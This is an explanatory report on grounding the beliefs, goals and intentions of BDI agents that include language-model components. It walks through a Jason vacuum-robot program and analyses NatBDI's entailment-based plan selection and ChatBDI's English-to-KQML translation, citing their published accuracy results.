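# Language-model components inside BDI agents and the grounding of their mental states

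## BDI agents, language models and what grounding a mental state requires

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores three kinds of data under psychological names and consults them to choose its next action. Its beliefs describe the world. Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, describe what the program should bring about. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of the field, traces it from philosophy into formal logic and then into programming languages. Engineers still build robots this way, including the mail carrier in *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*.

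Since 2023, researchers have put language models inside BDI agents. A language model is a neural network that continues a text with what is likely to come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The combination, here called a hybrid, makes an old worry more pressing. A programmer can call a variable a belief, and a language model can write "I believe the floor is dirty", but the word alone does not show that anything in the program functions as a belief. Grounding here means whatever makes such a name accurate.

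### A robot that vacuums four squares

The best-known BDI programming language is AgentSpeak, which Rao (1996) introduced, and a widely used interpreter for it is Jason. One of Jason's teaching examples is a robot that vacuums four squares, laid out two by two. It can suck up dirt and move left, right, up or down. Its sensors report which square it is on and whether that square is dirty or clean. Jason's *exercise answers* give several programs for the robot, and the last of them has this core:

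```
!clean.
+!clean : clean <- !move; !clean.
+!clean : dirty <- suck; !move; !clean.
```

The first line gives the robot its initial goal, `!clean`. The exclamation mark indicates an achievement goal, something to bring about, while plain `clean` is a belief about the current square. The other two lines are plans, and every AgentSpeak plan has three parts. The triggering event comes before the colon and is here `+!clean`, the addition of that goal. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the interpreter may use the plan. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps in order, including actions such as `suck` and further goals such as `!move`. Four more plans, one for each square, handle `!move` and send the robot round in a circuit. All the plans make up the plan library, and the current beliefs make up the belief base.

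Jason runs the program by repeating a loop called the reasoning cycle. Williams describes the loop in detail in a university lecture, *The Jason Interpreter*. Suppose the robot is on square 1, which is dirty. One cycle then goes as follows.

1. The interpreter collects the percepts, a list of symbols that the sensor code supplies: `pos(1)` and `dirty`.
2. It brings the belief base into line with that list, adding what is new and deleting what has dropped out. Each change also creates an event.
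3. It takes one event from the queue, by default the oldest. Say that this is `+!clean`.
4. It looks for plans with a matching trigger and finds both of the `+!clean` plans.
5. It checks their contexts against the belief base. `dirty` is there and `clean` is not, so only the plan that begins with `suck` may run.
6. It turns that plan into an intention.
7. It picks an intention, by default the one that has waited longest, and executes a single step of it. The robot sucks.

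The rest of the body, `!move; !clean`, stays in the intention. On a later turn `!move` becomes an event, the plan for square 1 handles it by executing `right`, and the final `!clean` starts the cycle again on square 2. Because every plan for the goal ends by posting the goal again, the robot never finishes it, and in Jason's terms it is a maintenance goal. Another one-line plan, which applies in all circumstances, restores the goal if anything goes wrong.

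### What a language model adds and what it lacks

The robot's program can represent a floor in only two states, and the sensor code has to report one of them. If somebody tells the robot that the cat has knocked over a plant in the hall, the robot does nothing, because the sentence matches no trigger. A programmer could add a belief for spilled soil, another for broken pottery and a plan for each, but there would always be more cases to add. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, find the same brittleness in the expert systems of the 1980s. Those systems failed on any question outside their rules, and their builders had to get each rule from a human expert. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, calls writing plans by hand tedious and highly error-prone, and offers a tool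 that derives them from a logical description of the task.

A language model supplies much of what the hand-written program lacks. It can turn the remark about the plant into `dirty(hall)` without a rule about cats, and it can suggest that someone pick up the broken pot before vacuuming starts. Its training text contains much ordinary knowledge about floors, soil and pets, written in the same free-form language that people use to give instructions.

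A language model does not have a separate store of beliefs that a person can read and edit. Bădică and colleagues explain the difference through two operations on a knowledge base: "Tell" adds a statement and "Ask" queries the base. A BDI agent supports both. In the Jason tutorial, an agent called Alice sends an agent called Bob a `tell` message containing `happy(bob)`. The interpreter adds the statement to Bob's belief base with a tag naming Alice as the source, and an `untell` message from Alice removes it. A debugging window shows Bob's current beliefs and intentions.

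A language model answers questions, so it has something like Ask, but Bădică and colleagues argue that it has no proper Tell. Their example is the invented news that Costin Bădică is the new chief executive of Google. If a user types this into a prompt, the model can take it into account in its reply, but its weights don't change, and the next user's conversation starts without it. Fine-tuning, or further training on new text, does change the weights, but it is expensive and affects the network broadly when a programmer would want to change only one entry.

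Designers can work around this by keeping notes outside the model and pasting the relevant ones into each prompt. These notes are as easy to read and edit as a belief base, but no fixed rule determines how the model uses them, since its output also depends on the rest of the prompt and on its training. Jason's context check, by contrast, applies the same rule every time it checks whether `dirty` is in the belief base.

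### Logics of belief and programs with beliefs

Even without a language model, it is fair to ask whether `dirty` should be called a belief. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who name a data structure "GOAL" or a main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they ought to show. His remedy, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of the researcher Melanie Mitchell, was to name the loop "G0034" and see whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood something. Renaming `dirty` to `g0034` throughout the vacuum program, including the sensor code, leaves the robot cleaning exactly as before, so the English word does not affect its behavior. If the symbol is a belief about dirt, that is because of the sensor that sets it and the actions that follow from it.

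BDI theorists set out to define the mental terms exactly, by writing logics for them. In the standard logic, as Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, present it, an agent believes a statement φ if φ is true in every possible state of the world that is compatible with what the agent believes. Write B for "the agent believes that". The definition then makes the following formula true of every agent:

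Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ) → Bψ

A logically omniscient agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, along with every logical truth, and its reasoning takes no time. If it believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, it also believes ψ. A Jason belief base, by contrast, is a list. If the list contains `dirty` and a fact recording that dirt implies visitors, the interpreter will not infer that there have been visitors unless the programmer has also written the implication as a rule that Jason can apply.

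Intentions and goals in Jason differ from their definitions in the same way. Bratman held that it is irrational to intend something while believing that it will not happen, and Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this and related ideas into nine principles for BDI logic. No step in Jason's cycle enforces them. If the robot on square 1 believes that something is blocking the way to the right, it will still adopt the plan to move right, because that plan's context mentions only the square. In the logic, a goal is a condition that the world should meet, but Jason treats a goal as finished once the body of its plan has run without failing. The Jason tutorial describes the desire at that point as "(hopefully) achieved".

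Rao gave the reason in the paper that introduced AgentSpeak. Proving theorems in the logics was too complex, so builders of actual systems tended to "use the three major attitudes as data structures, rather than as modal operators" (logical symbols like the B above). The year before, Rao and Georgeff (1995) had acknowledged that many system builders saw little practical relevance in the logics. With AgentSpeak, Rao tried starting instead from a language whose formal meaning comes from how its programs run. Bordini and Moreira (2004) built on this in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*. They defined belief, desire and intention in terms of the states of a running AgentSpeak program, then worked out which of the nine principles hold. This required a proof, even though the shared vocabulary suggests that the answer is already known.

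Alechina and Logan start with the computer's memory and define a fixed translation from its contents to statements about the world. If the location for a temperature sensor holds the number 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees outside. An agent whose two sensors disagree may believe both a statement and its negation, and one whose sensor has failed may have no belief on the matter. The translation makes it possible to read beliefs off a program, which is necessary for verifying the program by model checking (an automatic search through all its possible runs). In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) add that the traditional logics also leave out the plan library, and so don't account for what a particular agent can do.

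For Alechina and Logan, a belief is grounded when there is a clear relation between the word and the state of the machine. This is much better than a label. But their translation does not depend on whether the resulting statements are true, so a belief can be grounded in their sense and still be false.

### Accuracy, control and completeness

A wider notion of grounding also has to cover the links to the world and to action. The following chapters use three questions to assess grounding in this wider sense. The questions are meant for comparing systems and are not an established test from the literature.

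- Accuracy: does the state match the world or, if it is a goal or a plan, what the speaker or the programmer meant?
- Control: does changing the state change what the agent does, in the way that the name of the state implies?
- Completeness: do the recorded states account for the action, or did some unrecorded influence decide it?

Parts of this have precedents in philosophy. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the special standard of correctness for belief, so that a false belief is defective as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use is close to what this report calls control. Coherence is a weaker guide because, according to the paper, many structures in a network are likely to pass the usual coherence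 tests without being beliefs. A hybrid also needs completeness, which is not among the four criteria. Its belief base may be accurate, and the interpreter may consult it faithfully, while a call to a language model settles the matter outside the belief base.

The vacuum robot does best on control. The interpreter selects the plan that sucks when the belief base contains `dirty` and the plan that only moves when it contains `clean`. No experiment is needed to establish this, because the context check reads only the belief base. This control is limited, however, because Jason checks the context when it selects a plan and not again while the plan is running. If someone wipes the floor just before `suck`, the robot sucks anyway. Léveillé counts this commitment to every step of a selected plan as a major limitation of BDI agents. Programmers can weaken the commitment, but only case by case. In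 the Jason tutorial, for example, Alice makes Bob start saying hello, and he would keep saying it after she withdraws the belief that triggered it. The tutorial therefore adds a plan whose only purpose is to drop the intention when the belief is removed.

The accuracy of beliefs depends on code outside the AgentSpeak program. Embedded-BDI's *vacuum cleaner example*, a version of the same robot for small devices, shows this code. The programmer writes a function called `update_dirty`, and the belief `dirty` is whatever the function returns. In the demonstration, it returns the variable that the simulator uses to represent dirt, so the belief cannot be wrong. On a real floor, the function would have to read a sensor, and sensors sometimes give wrong readings. Programmers can also make mistakes. If the results of `update_dirty` and `update_clean` were swapped, the robot would vacuum the clean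 squares and skip the dirty ones, even though every step of the reasoning cycle worked as designed. Beliefs can also be missing. An earlier program among Jason's answers has one set of plans for dirty squares and another for clean squares. If it runs for long enough, the robot stops because it occasionally perceives neither dirty nor clean.

The robot does well on completeness, provided that the account of its behavior includes the plan library and the interpreter's selection rules as well as its beliefs, goals and intentions. In the simplest of the Jason answers, one plan responds to dirt by sucking and others respond to each square by moving on. That robot leaves dirt behind and then tries to suck on clean squares, even though its sensors are right and each plan is sensible on its own. The interpreter happens to take the location event from the queue before the dirt event, so the robot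 has already moved when it sucks. The order of the plans in the file matters too. Bob has one plan for speaking on Fridays, with exclamation marks, and another for speaking on any day but Monday. Both plans apply on a Friday, and Jason uses the one that comes first. A person can read the mental states, plans and selection rules of a classical BDI agent and trace an action back through them step by step.

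### Where a language model can go

Agiollo and Omicini sort machine-learning components by the part of the BDI architecture they serve: beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They do so partly because they object to the habit of building agents around a model and dropping the mental categories as unnecessary. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which describes one of the hybrids, finds little work so far on putting language models into established agent toolkits. The work it lists ranges from chat interfaces for BDI agents to an entire reasoning cycle that runs on a model. Sorting the hybrids by the model's job helps with questions of grounding, because a mistake has different consequences in each job. There are five main places to put the model.

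- Interpreting input. The model turns "the hall is a mess" into the belief `dirty(hall)` or the goal `!clean(hall)`, as in ChatBDI. The interpreter treats the result like any other belief or goal, so control is intact. The doubt is about accuracy, since the speaker may have been making a request or only complaining.
- Testing a context. The agent holds the sentence "there is soil all over the carpet", and a model judges whether this implies "the floor is dirty", as in NatBDI. A wrong judgment leaves the belief itself true and cuts it off from the action that should follow.
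- Writing a plan. The library has no plan for a goal, so the model composes one while the agent is running, as in an extension of the BDI language JaKtA. People can inspect the new plan like any other, but its trigger may promise something that its body does not deliver.
- Making a choice inside a plan. A step in the body sends a question to the model, such as which room to clean first, and the agent acts on the reply, as in programs written in ASTRA, a relative of AgentSpeak. The belief base may contain nothing that explains the reply, and completeness suffers accordingly.
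- Producing all the states as text. A prompt asks the model to write out beliefs, desires and intentions and then to name an action. No interpreter stands between the written belief and the action, so whether editing the one would change the other is something that only an experiment can settle.

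## NatBDI: choosing plans by textual entailment

NatBDI is a BDI agent that uses a language model only to test whether a plan's context holds. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, designed it for text-only simulated worlds. The agent's beliefs and the triggers, contexts and steps of its plans are all English sentences. When no plan applies, the agent chooses its next action using a policy it learned beforehand by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

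The context test relies on natural-language inference, also called textual entailment. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels. "Entailment" means that a person who accepted the premise would normally accept the hypothesis, "contradiction" that the person would reject it, and "neutral" that the premise does not settle whether it is true. Entailment in this sense is looser than logical proof. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most readers would accept the hypothesis, although a company can see its costs grow without reporting it.

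For its main experiments, NatBDI uses RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on a collection of labeled sentence pairs called MultiNLI. The model is far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and it outputs a label rather than text.

### One cycle on a melting task

The agent acts in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science that *ScienceWorld* (2022) introduced as a benchmark. The player reads a description of a room and types commands. The simulation has 30 tasks and eight working rooms, according to *DAVIS* (2024), which describes another agent for it. Each task comes in many variations, some of which close off rooms or remove equipment. To melt a substance, for example, the agent has to find it, put it in a suitable container and find a device to heat it.

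A developer could write the beginning of a solution in NatBDI's format like this:

```
IF your task is to melt ice
THEN:
PLAN TO fetch a pot,
PLAN TO heat the ice

IF your task is to fetch a pot
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
AND you see a closed cupboard
THEN:
open cupboard,
pick up metal pot
```

The capitalized keywords divide each plan into the same three parts as an AgentSpeak plan. `IF` introduces the trigger, `CONSIDERING` the context and `THEN` the body. `PLAN TO` marks a subgoal, and every other line in the body is a command for the simulation.

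Suppose the agent starts in the kitchen with the task of melting ice. ScienceWorld prints a paragraph about the room, and NatBDI splits it into sentences, which become the new belief base and replace all earlier beliefs. This avoids stale beliefs, because ScienceWorld describes the current surroundings in full after each command, but the agent also forgets the kitchen when it walks into the hall.

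The first plan has no context, so the agent adopts it and takes up the subgoal of fetching a pot. The second plan matches that subgoal and has two context sentences. NatBDI pairs each of them with each belief and runs the classifier on every pair. For two of the beliefs, Ichida and colleagues give these results:

| Context sentence | Belief: "this room is called the kitchen" | Belief: "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" |
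|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | entailed | not entailed |
| "you see a closed cupboard" | not entailed | entailed |

A plan with context C applies, given the belief base B, under this condition:

for every sentence c in C, there is a belief b in B such that b entails c according to the classifier.

Each row of the table contains an "entailed" result, so the plan applies. The agent opens the cupboard, receives a new description, rewrites its beliefs and picks up the pot. Then it moves on to heating the ice.

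If no plan for heating applied, the attempt would fail and the learned policy would take over. This policy is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), which estimates how much reward each available command will bring. NatBDI makes the chosen command the one-line body of a plan and adopts that plan as an intention. In the experiments, the policy could act for at most 50 turns.

### Entailment compared with a logical query

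Jason would test the same context by searching the belief base for symbols such as `in(kitchen)`, or for rules that imply them. A developer would first have to write code that turns "this room is called the kitchen" into `in(kitchen)`, and extend it for every other phrasing the simulation might print. The classifier makes that code unnecessary. A developer who knows no agent programming language can write the context in ordinary words, which don't have to match the simulation's wording.

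In exchange, the developer loses the guarantees of a query, starting with a clear meaning for "no". NatBDI merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single negative answer. Ichida and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption, meaning that whatever the agent cannot infer counts as false. Suppose the description mentions a stove but not whether it works. "The stove works" and "the stove is broken" are then both neutral, so NatBDI treats both as false, and an agent with one plan for each case will use neither.

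A logical system with a closed world avoids this situation because it treats "the stove works" as false if it can't establish that it is true. Jason offers two kinds of negation. `not works(stove)` succeeds whenever the belief is absent, while `~works(stove)` succeeds only if the agent explicitly believes that the stove does not work. NatBDI's format has no negation operator, so a negative condition has to be written as another sentence for the classifier to judge. A neutral label also doesn't prompt the agent to find out more. By contrast, *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-World Goal-Oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* makes determining what the agent needs to sense before it can act part of the planning problem.

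NatBDI also compares a context sentence with only one belief at a time. If one belief places the ice in the bowl and another places the bowl on the stove, neither alone entails that the ice is on the stove. A single Jason rule would combine them, but in NatBDI the result depends on whether the two facts arrived in the same sentence.

Long descriptions also make errors more likely, because a context sentence passes if the classifier wrongly returns "entailed" for even one belief. For illustration, if the classifier made this mistake on 1% of unrelated pairs, independently, a context sentence compared with 20 beliefs would pass wrongly with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Adding more context sentences makes it less likely that the whole context passes wrongly, because all of them must pass, but it also gives the classifier more chances to miss a real entailment.

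### How a wrong entailment triggers a plan

Consider an invented plan for the second half of the melting task:

```
IF your task is to heat the ice
CONSIDERING the metal pot contains ice
THEN:
move metal pot to stove,
activate stove
```

The agent believes, correctly, that "the metal pot is next to a bowl that contains ice". This does not entail the context sentence, which says that the pot contains ice, but the belief includes every word of that sentence in the same order. Ichida and colleagues point out that inference models use shared words as a shortcut, so a classifier might misjudge a pair like this, although RoBERTa could well get this one right.

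If the classifier answers "entailed", the agent puts an empty pot on the stove and turns on the heat, while the ice stays in the bowl. ScienceWorld accepts both commands, so there is no error message. The belief base contains only true sentences, so inspecting it would not reveal that the agent acted on the false claim that the pot contains ice. A log of the classifier's answers would show which pair was mislabeled, but not why.

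In Jason, `contains(metal_pot, ice)` does not match `contains(bowl, ice)`, so the interpreter would not select the plan. The agent could still make the mistake if the code that reads the description confused the containers, but a programmer could find and permanently fix that bug. NatBDI's developer can reword the context or fine-tune the classifier, but would then have to retest the other plans.

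### Paraphrases and chains of inference

Rewording is unreliable because an inference model may change its label even when the meaning stays the same. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested several inference models, including RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, the combination that NatBDI uses. For pairs that the tested model had labeled correctly, they had another model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept only paraphrases that the tested model classified as both entailing the original and entailed by it. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrases were equivalent in 99% of a sample. For 11.56% of the MultiNLI pairs, at least one paraphrase changed RoBERTa's label. The figure was 14.98% on SNLI, which RoBERTa had not been trained on, and between 35% and 45% on three deliberately difficult sets.

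The hypothesis in NatBDI is the context sentence, so the test corresponds to a developer rephrasing a `CONSIDERING` line. Some of the label changes would be harmless, because NatBDI treats neutral and contradiction the same. But ScienceWorld's lists of furniture and utensils are unlike the text in MultiNLI, and the results were worse for unfamiliar text.

Changing the subject matter can have the same effect as changing the wording. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word in both the premise and the hypothesis while preserving the inference. The equivalent in NatBDI would be replacing "stove" with "furnace" in both the belief and the context. Models did about as well on the new pairs as on the old when each pair was scored separately, but scores fell below the original accuracy when a model had to get well over half of a problem's variants right to solve it. Two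 general-purpose language models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern, though both date from 2024 and are small by current standards. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) describes a related inconsistency, in which a model correctly judges whether "the people are friends" in one situation but not in another. According to the research reviewed in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the problem persists in larger models. One study it cites found that trivial changes to a prompt's format changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

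Logical entailment also carries through chains. If P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give an example in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. John being on a train to Berlin (P) entails that he is traveling to Berlin (H), which contradicts his having lunch in Berlin (Z). They tested a classifier based on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, that scored about 90% on a standard test. In about 46% of the triples where it judged that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it did not judge that P contradicts Z. In a larger test that combined this rule with three similar ones, the violation rate was about 15%. Question-answering models make similar mistakes. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites one that agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet.

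A NatBDI developer therefore cannot verify a chain of entailments by checking each step separately. The classifier may accept that a bowl of frozen water is a bowl of ice, and that a bowl of ice is something to melt, but still not accept that a bowl of frozen water is something to melt. Li and colleagues greatly reduced such violations by penalizing them during training, so the problem is not inherent in neural classifiers. Ichida and colleagues, however, used ready-made models from a public repository.

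### The 2024 experiments

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two ScienceWorld tasks: melting a substance (nine variations) and finding a non-living thing and putting it into a given container (75 variations). They based the plans on the step-by-step solutions that ScienceWorld's creators supply, and generated plans for walking between rooms automatically from the results of a search. The baseline was the DRRN policy acting alone. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give credit for partial progress.

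For melting, the averages over the nine variations were as follows:

| Plans supplied | Score from plans | Score from fallback | Total score | Actions from plans | Actions from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 5.11 | 44.44 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 10.89 | 33.33 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 17.11 | 22.22 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 20.89 | 16.67 |

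On the easier task, the policy alone scored 0.66, partly because the task awards half the score just for picking up a non-living object. With 30 plans, the agent scored 0.98.

The gain is large, but it comes mainly from the plans, which contain nearly optimal solutions that the policy had to learn. The experiment includes no conventional BDI agent with the same plans and a hand-written parser, so it doesn't measure what the classifier adds. The melting task has nine variations, so a single success or failure can move its average by up to 0.11.

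A second experiment says more about the context test. Ichida and colleagues kept the full plan library and exchanged the classifier:

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Score, finding | Score, melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

RoBERTa was about six points more accurate than BERT and scored twice as high on melting. With RoBERTa, melting took an average of 5.67 plans in sequence per run, while finding took 2.84. If a context test fails, the agent can't reach any of the later subgoals. If each of six selections had a 90% chance of success, the whole series would succeed only 53% of the time.

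These 2024 results came from small classifiers and a policy that was weak even then. Researchers now train language models to choose every ScienceWorld action. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for instance, the model receives the task, its recent history and a list of permitted actions, then writes out its reasoning before picking one.

### What governs NatBDI's actions

NatBDI's beliefs are accurate in these experiments because they are the simulator's description split into sentences. The agent cannot misperceive anything, like the vacuum robot whose dirt sensor reads the simulator's variable. A robot in a real kitchen would need another component to describe what its camera sees, and that component could be wrong.

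The developer writes a plan's context, but the classifier determines which situations satisfy it. Changing the belief "the cupboard door is closed" to "the cupboard door is open" should rule out the plan for opening it, and with a good classifier it usually will. But rewording the belief may also rule out the plan, even if the meaning stays the same. Ichida and colleagues did not test the effect of editing beliefs. They did swap classifiers while keeping the plan sentences the same, and the agent succeeded or failed depending on which classifier it used.

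While NatBDI is running a plan, the record of its behavior is fairly complete. A person can read the plan, the beliefs and the pairs that the classifier accepted, but not the reason for each label. The record explains much less about the fallback policy's choices. The agent records each choice as an intention, but that intention is a single command with no context to explain it. The policy takes the current beliefs as input, so they may well influence the choice, but how they do so depends on the network's weights.

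Even with all 13 melting plans, the policy supplied an average of 16.67 of the agent's 37.56 actions, or 44%, and added nothing to the score. The averages suggest that the policy used all 50 of its turns in some of the nine variations and never acted in the others, since this pattern would produce every figure in the last column of the melting table. With 13 plans, the agent would have ended three variations with 50 commands that no plan explains, and readable plans would account for everything it did in the other six. Ichida and colleagues hope that better reinforcement learning will make the fallback more useful. That would probably raise the score, but more of the agent's successes would then come from a policy that nobody can read.

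### Later work

Ichida (2025) continued the project in a doctoral thesis, *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments*. Other groups have changed the parts that caused problems. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) object that a person has to write every NatBDI plan and that each plan is tied to particular things, such as the metal pot. Their agent prompts a general-purpose language model to select a plan, or to write one when none fits. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a ScienceWorld agent that also states its conditions in plain language but checks them after acting. It first looks at evidence from the simulation, such as a rejected command or a completed task, and queries a language model only when that evidence is inconclusive.

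*Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language*, a University of Manchester project proposal dated January 4, 2026, aims to reproduce NatBDI inside an established BDI framework such as Jason and test it on more ScienceWorld tasks. If time allows, the project would also add another kind of fallback, in which the agent asks a person what to do and stores the answer in its plan library. The agent would then have a human-readable plan the next time the same situation arose.

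## ChatBDI: turning human speech into beliefs and goals

ChatBDI lets people exchange ordinary sentences with BDI agents written in Jason. Unlike NatBDI, it leaves the agents' reasoning unchanged and uses a language model only to translate between English and the agents' message format. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) sketched the framework in the two-page *ChatBDI* and described the design and tests in their full paper, *Let Me Talk to You!*, later that year.

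ChatBDI is designed for existing agents. A programmer can attach it to a Jason program without rewriting the program, and the agents then receive a person's messages in the same form as messages from one another.

### Speech acts in KQML

Jason agents communicate in KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Each message has a sender, a receiver, a content and a performative, which is the kind of speech act that the sender is performing. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated speaking as a way of acting. A person who says "the door is open" may be giving information or asking somebody to close it. In KQML, the sender has to specify which. ChatBDI relies mainly on these performatives:

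| Performative | Effect on the receiver |
|---|---|
| `tell` | adds the content to its beliefs, tagged with the sender's name |
| `achieve` | adds the content to its goals |
| `askOne` | replies with one belief that matches the content |
| `tellHow` | adds a plan to its plan library |
| `askHow` | replies with a plan for a given triggering event |

The effect of a message depends on its performative as well as its content. If an agent receives `place_bid(flight, may, 3, paris, athens, 340)` with the performative `achieve`, the content becomes a goal, and the interpreter looks for a plan that places the bid. With `tell`, the same content becomes a belief, and the agent places no bid unless the programmer has written a plan that reacts to that belief.

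### From a sentence to a belief

In the main example of the full ChatBDI paper, a user named Giacomo writes to an agent called `maria` in English about a 255-euro bid for the Paris to Athens flight on December 15. The agent already has a belief about an earlier bid, `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`.

1. It collects the agent's vocabulary. Before any conversation starts, an intermediary agent called ChatBDInt uses `tellHow` to give every other agent some new plans. One of them makes the agent report its current beliefs, the triggers of its plans and the beliefs that its plan contexts mention. When Giacomo's sentence arrives, ChatBDInt sends an `achieve` message that runs this plan and gets `maria`'s list back.
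2. It finds the nearest literal. A literal is a single statement in the agent's notation, such as the April bid. A small neural network converts the sentence and every literal on the list into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ChatBDInt compares them by the angle between them and picks the closest literal, here one of the bids. If none is close enough, it shows Giacomo a "not understood" message and stops.
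3. It classifies the speech act. A language model reads the sentence and chooses a performative. Giacomo is reporting something, so the right answer is `tell`.
4. It fills in the content. The language model receives the old bid and the new sentence, with instructions to change the first to fit the second. It should produce `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.
5. It delivers the message, with Giacomo as the sender. Jason adds the bid to `maria`'s belief base with the tag `source(giacomo)`.

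The angle in the second step comes from a standard formula. For embeddings u and v,

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

From here on, Jason's reasoning cycle runs as usual, without the language model. Agiollo and Omicini likewise describe the step from goal to plan in ChatBDI as purely symbolic.

The demonstrations use Jason programs that other people had published. In one, an auctioneer agent announces a request and several other agents bid. A person joined through the chat, placed two bids and won with the second. The auctioneer's program handled them like any other bids. Gatti and colleagues made only small technical changes, such as adding delays so that everything could start properly.

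In another demonstration, a user asks an agent to build a house, and the agent auctions the work to building companies. The original agent had no plan for receiving such a request, so Gatti and colleagues had to write two. Translation lets a person ask for anything the agent has a plan for, but it does not give the agent new abilities.

### Accuracy over ten domains

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation from English to KQML on sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking, car control and house building. For each sentence they wrote down the correct performative and the correct content, then ran a range of models on the set:

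| Step | Average over models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest literal | 82.9% | 87.3% (all-minilm:33m) |
| Speech act | 63.6% | over 90% (qwen3:8b) |
| Exact content | 25.2% | 45% (qwen2.5:7b) |
| Speech act and content both correct | 17.5% | – |

The last row is close to what one would expect if the two kinds of error had nothing to do with each other:

0.636 × 0.252 ≈ 0.16

The actual figure is slightly higher, perhaps because the averages pool strong and weak models, and strong models tend to do well on both steps. Among translations with exactly the right content, about 69% also had the right speech act (0.175 / 0.252), hardly more than the 63.6% for all sentences, so correct content is weak evidence of a correct speech act. Even a perfect speech-act classifier could not have raised the share with both right above 25.2%, because the content was wrong in all other cases.

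If errors remained independent, combining the best classifier with the best content generator would produce about 41% of messages without errors (0.9 × 0.45). That is much better than 17.5%, but more than half of the messages would still contain an error.

The joint figure also leaves out errors in retrieving the literal. In the content test, the model received literals that already had the right predicate (the word before the parenthesis, such as `bid`), but in a real conversation the retrieved literal may have the wrong one. If retrieval errors are also independent of the others, the average for all three steps falls to about 0.829 × 0.175, or 14.5%.

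These numbers may not be the limit of the method. Gatti and colleagues ran everything on a 2021 laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they used small models, and they single out those with 7 or 8 billion parameters as competitive. Much larger models were already available. The ten domains also contain only 229 sentences in total. The reported 3,435 retrieval tests are exactly fifteen times that number, so they probably repeat the same sentences under different settings.

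The scoring also requires an exact match, and one error shown in the paper differs from the correct answer only in capital letters and quotation marks. Gatti and colleagues point out that ordinary text-processing code could repair many such cases. The 25.2% score therefore understates how often the model understood the sentence.

This score is a fairer measure of what would happen in Jason without the repair code. A capital letter marks a variable in AgentSpeak, and a variable can match anything. If the model writes `Paris` and `Athens`, `maria` ends up with a bid for a flight between any two cities. Quotation marks turn a symbol into a string, and a plan that expects `paris` will not match `"paris"`. The score may even be too high, because the scoring masked numbers before comparing. If masking means that all numbers count as the same, a bid with the wrong price would still have scored as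 exact.

The tests also leave out requests. They cover statements, using the performative `tell`, and questions, using `askOne` for one matching belief and `askAll` for all of them. They don't include `achieve`, the performative that turns a sentence into a goal, so ChatBDI's accuracy on requests like "build me a house" remains unmeasured.

### A false belief that works perfectly

Suppose that the model gets everything right except the order of the cities. The agent `maria` now has this belief:

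`bid(flight, december, 15, athens, paris, 255)[source(giacomo)]`

The interpreter handles this belief like any other. If `maria` has a plan for comparing bids from Athens to Paris, the belief will trigger it, and if a programmer deletes the belief in time, the plan will no longer apply. Control is as good as in any Jason program, but the belief is inaccurate. It matches neither the world nor what Giacomo meant, and the agent still acts on it.

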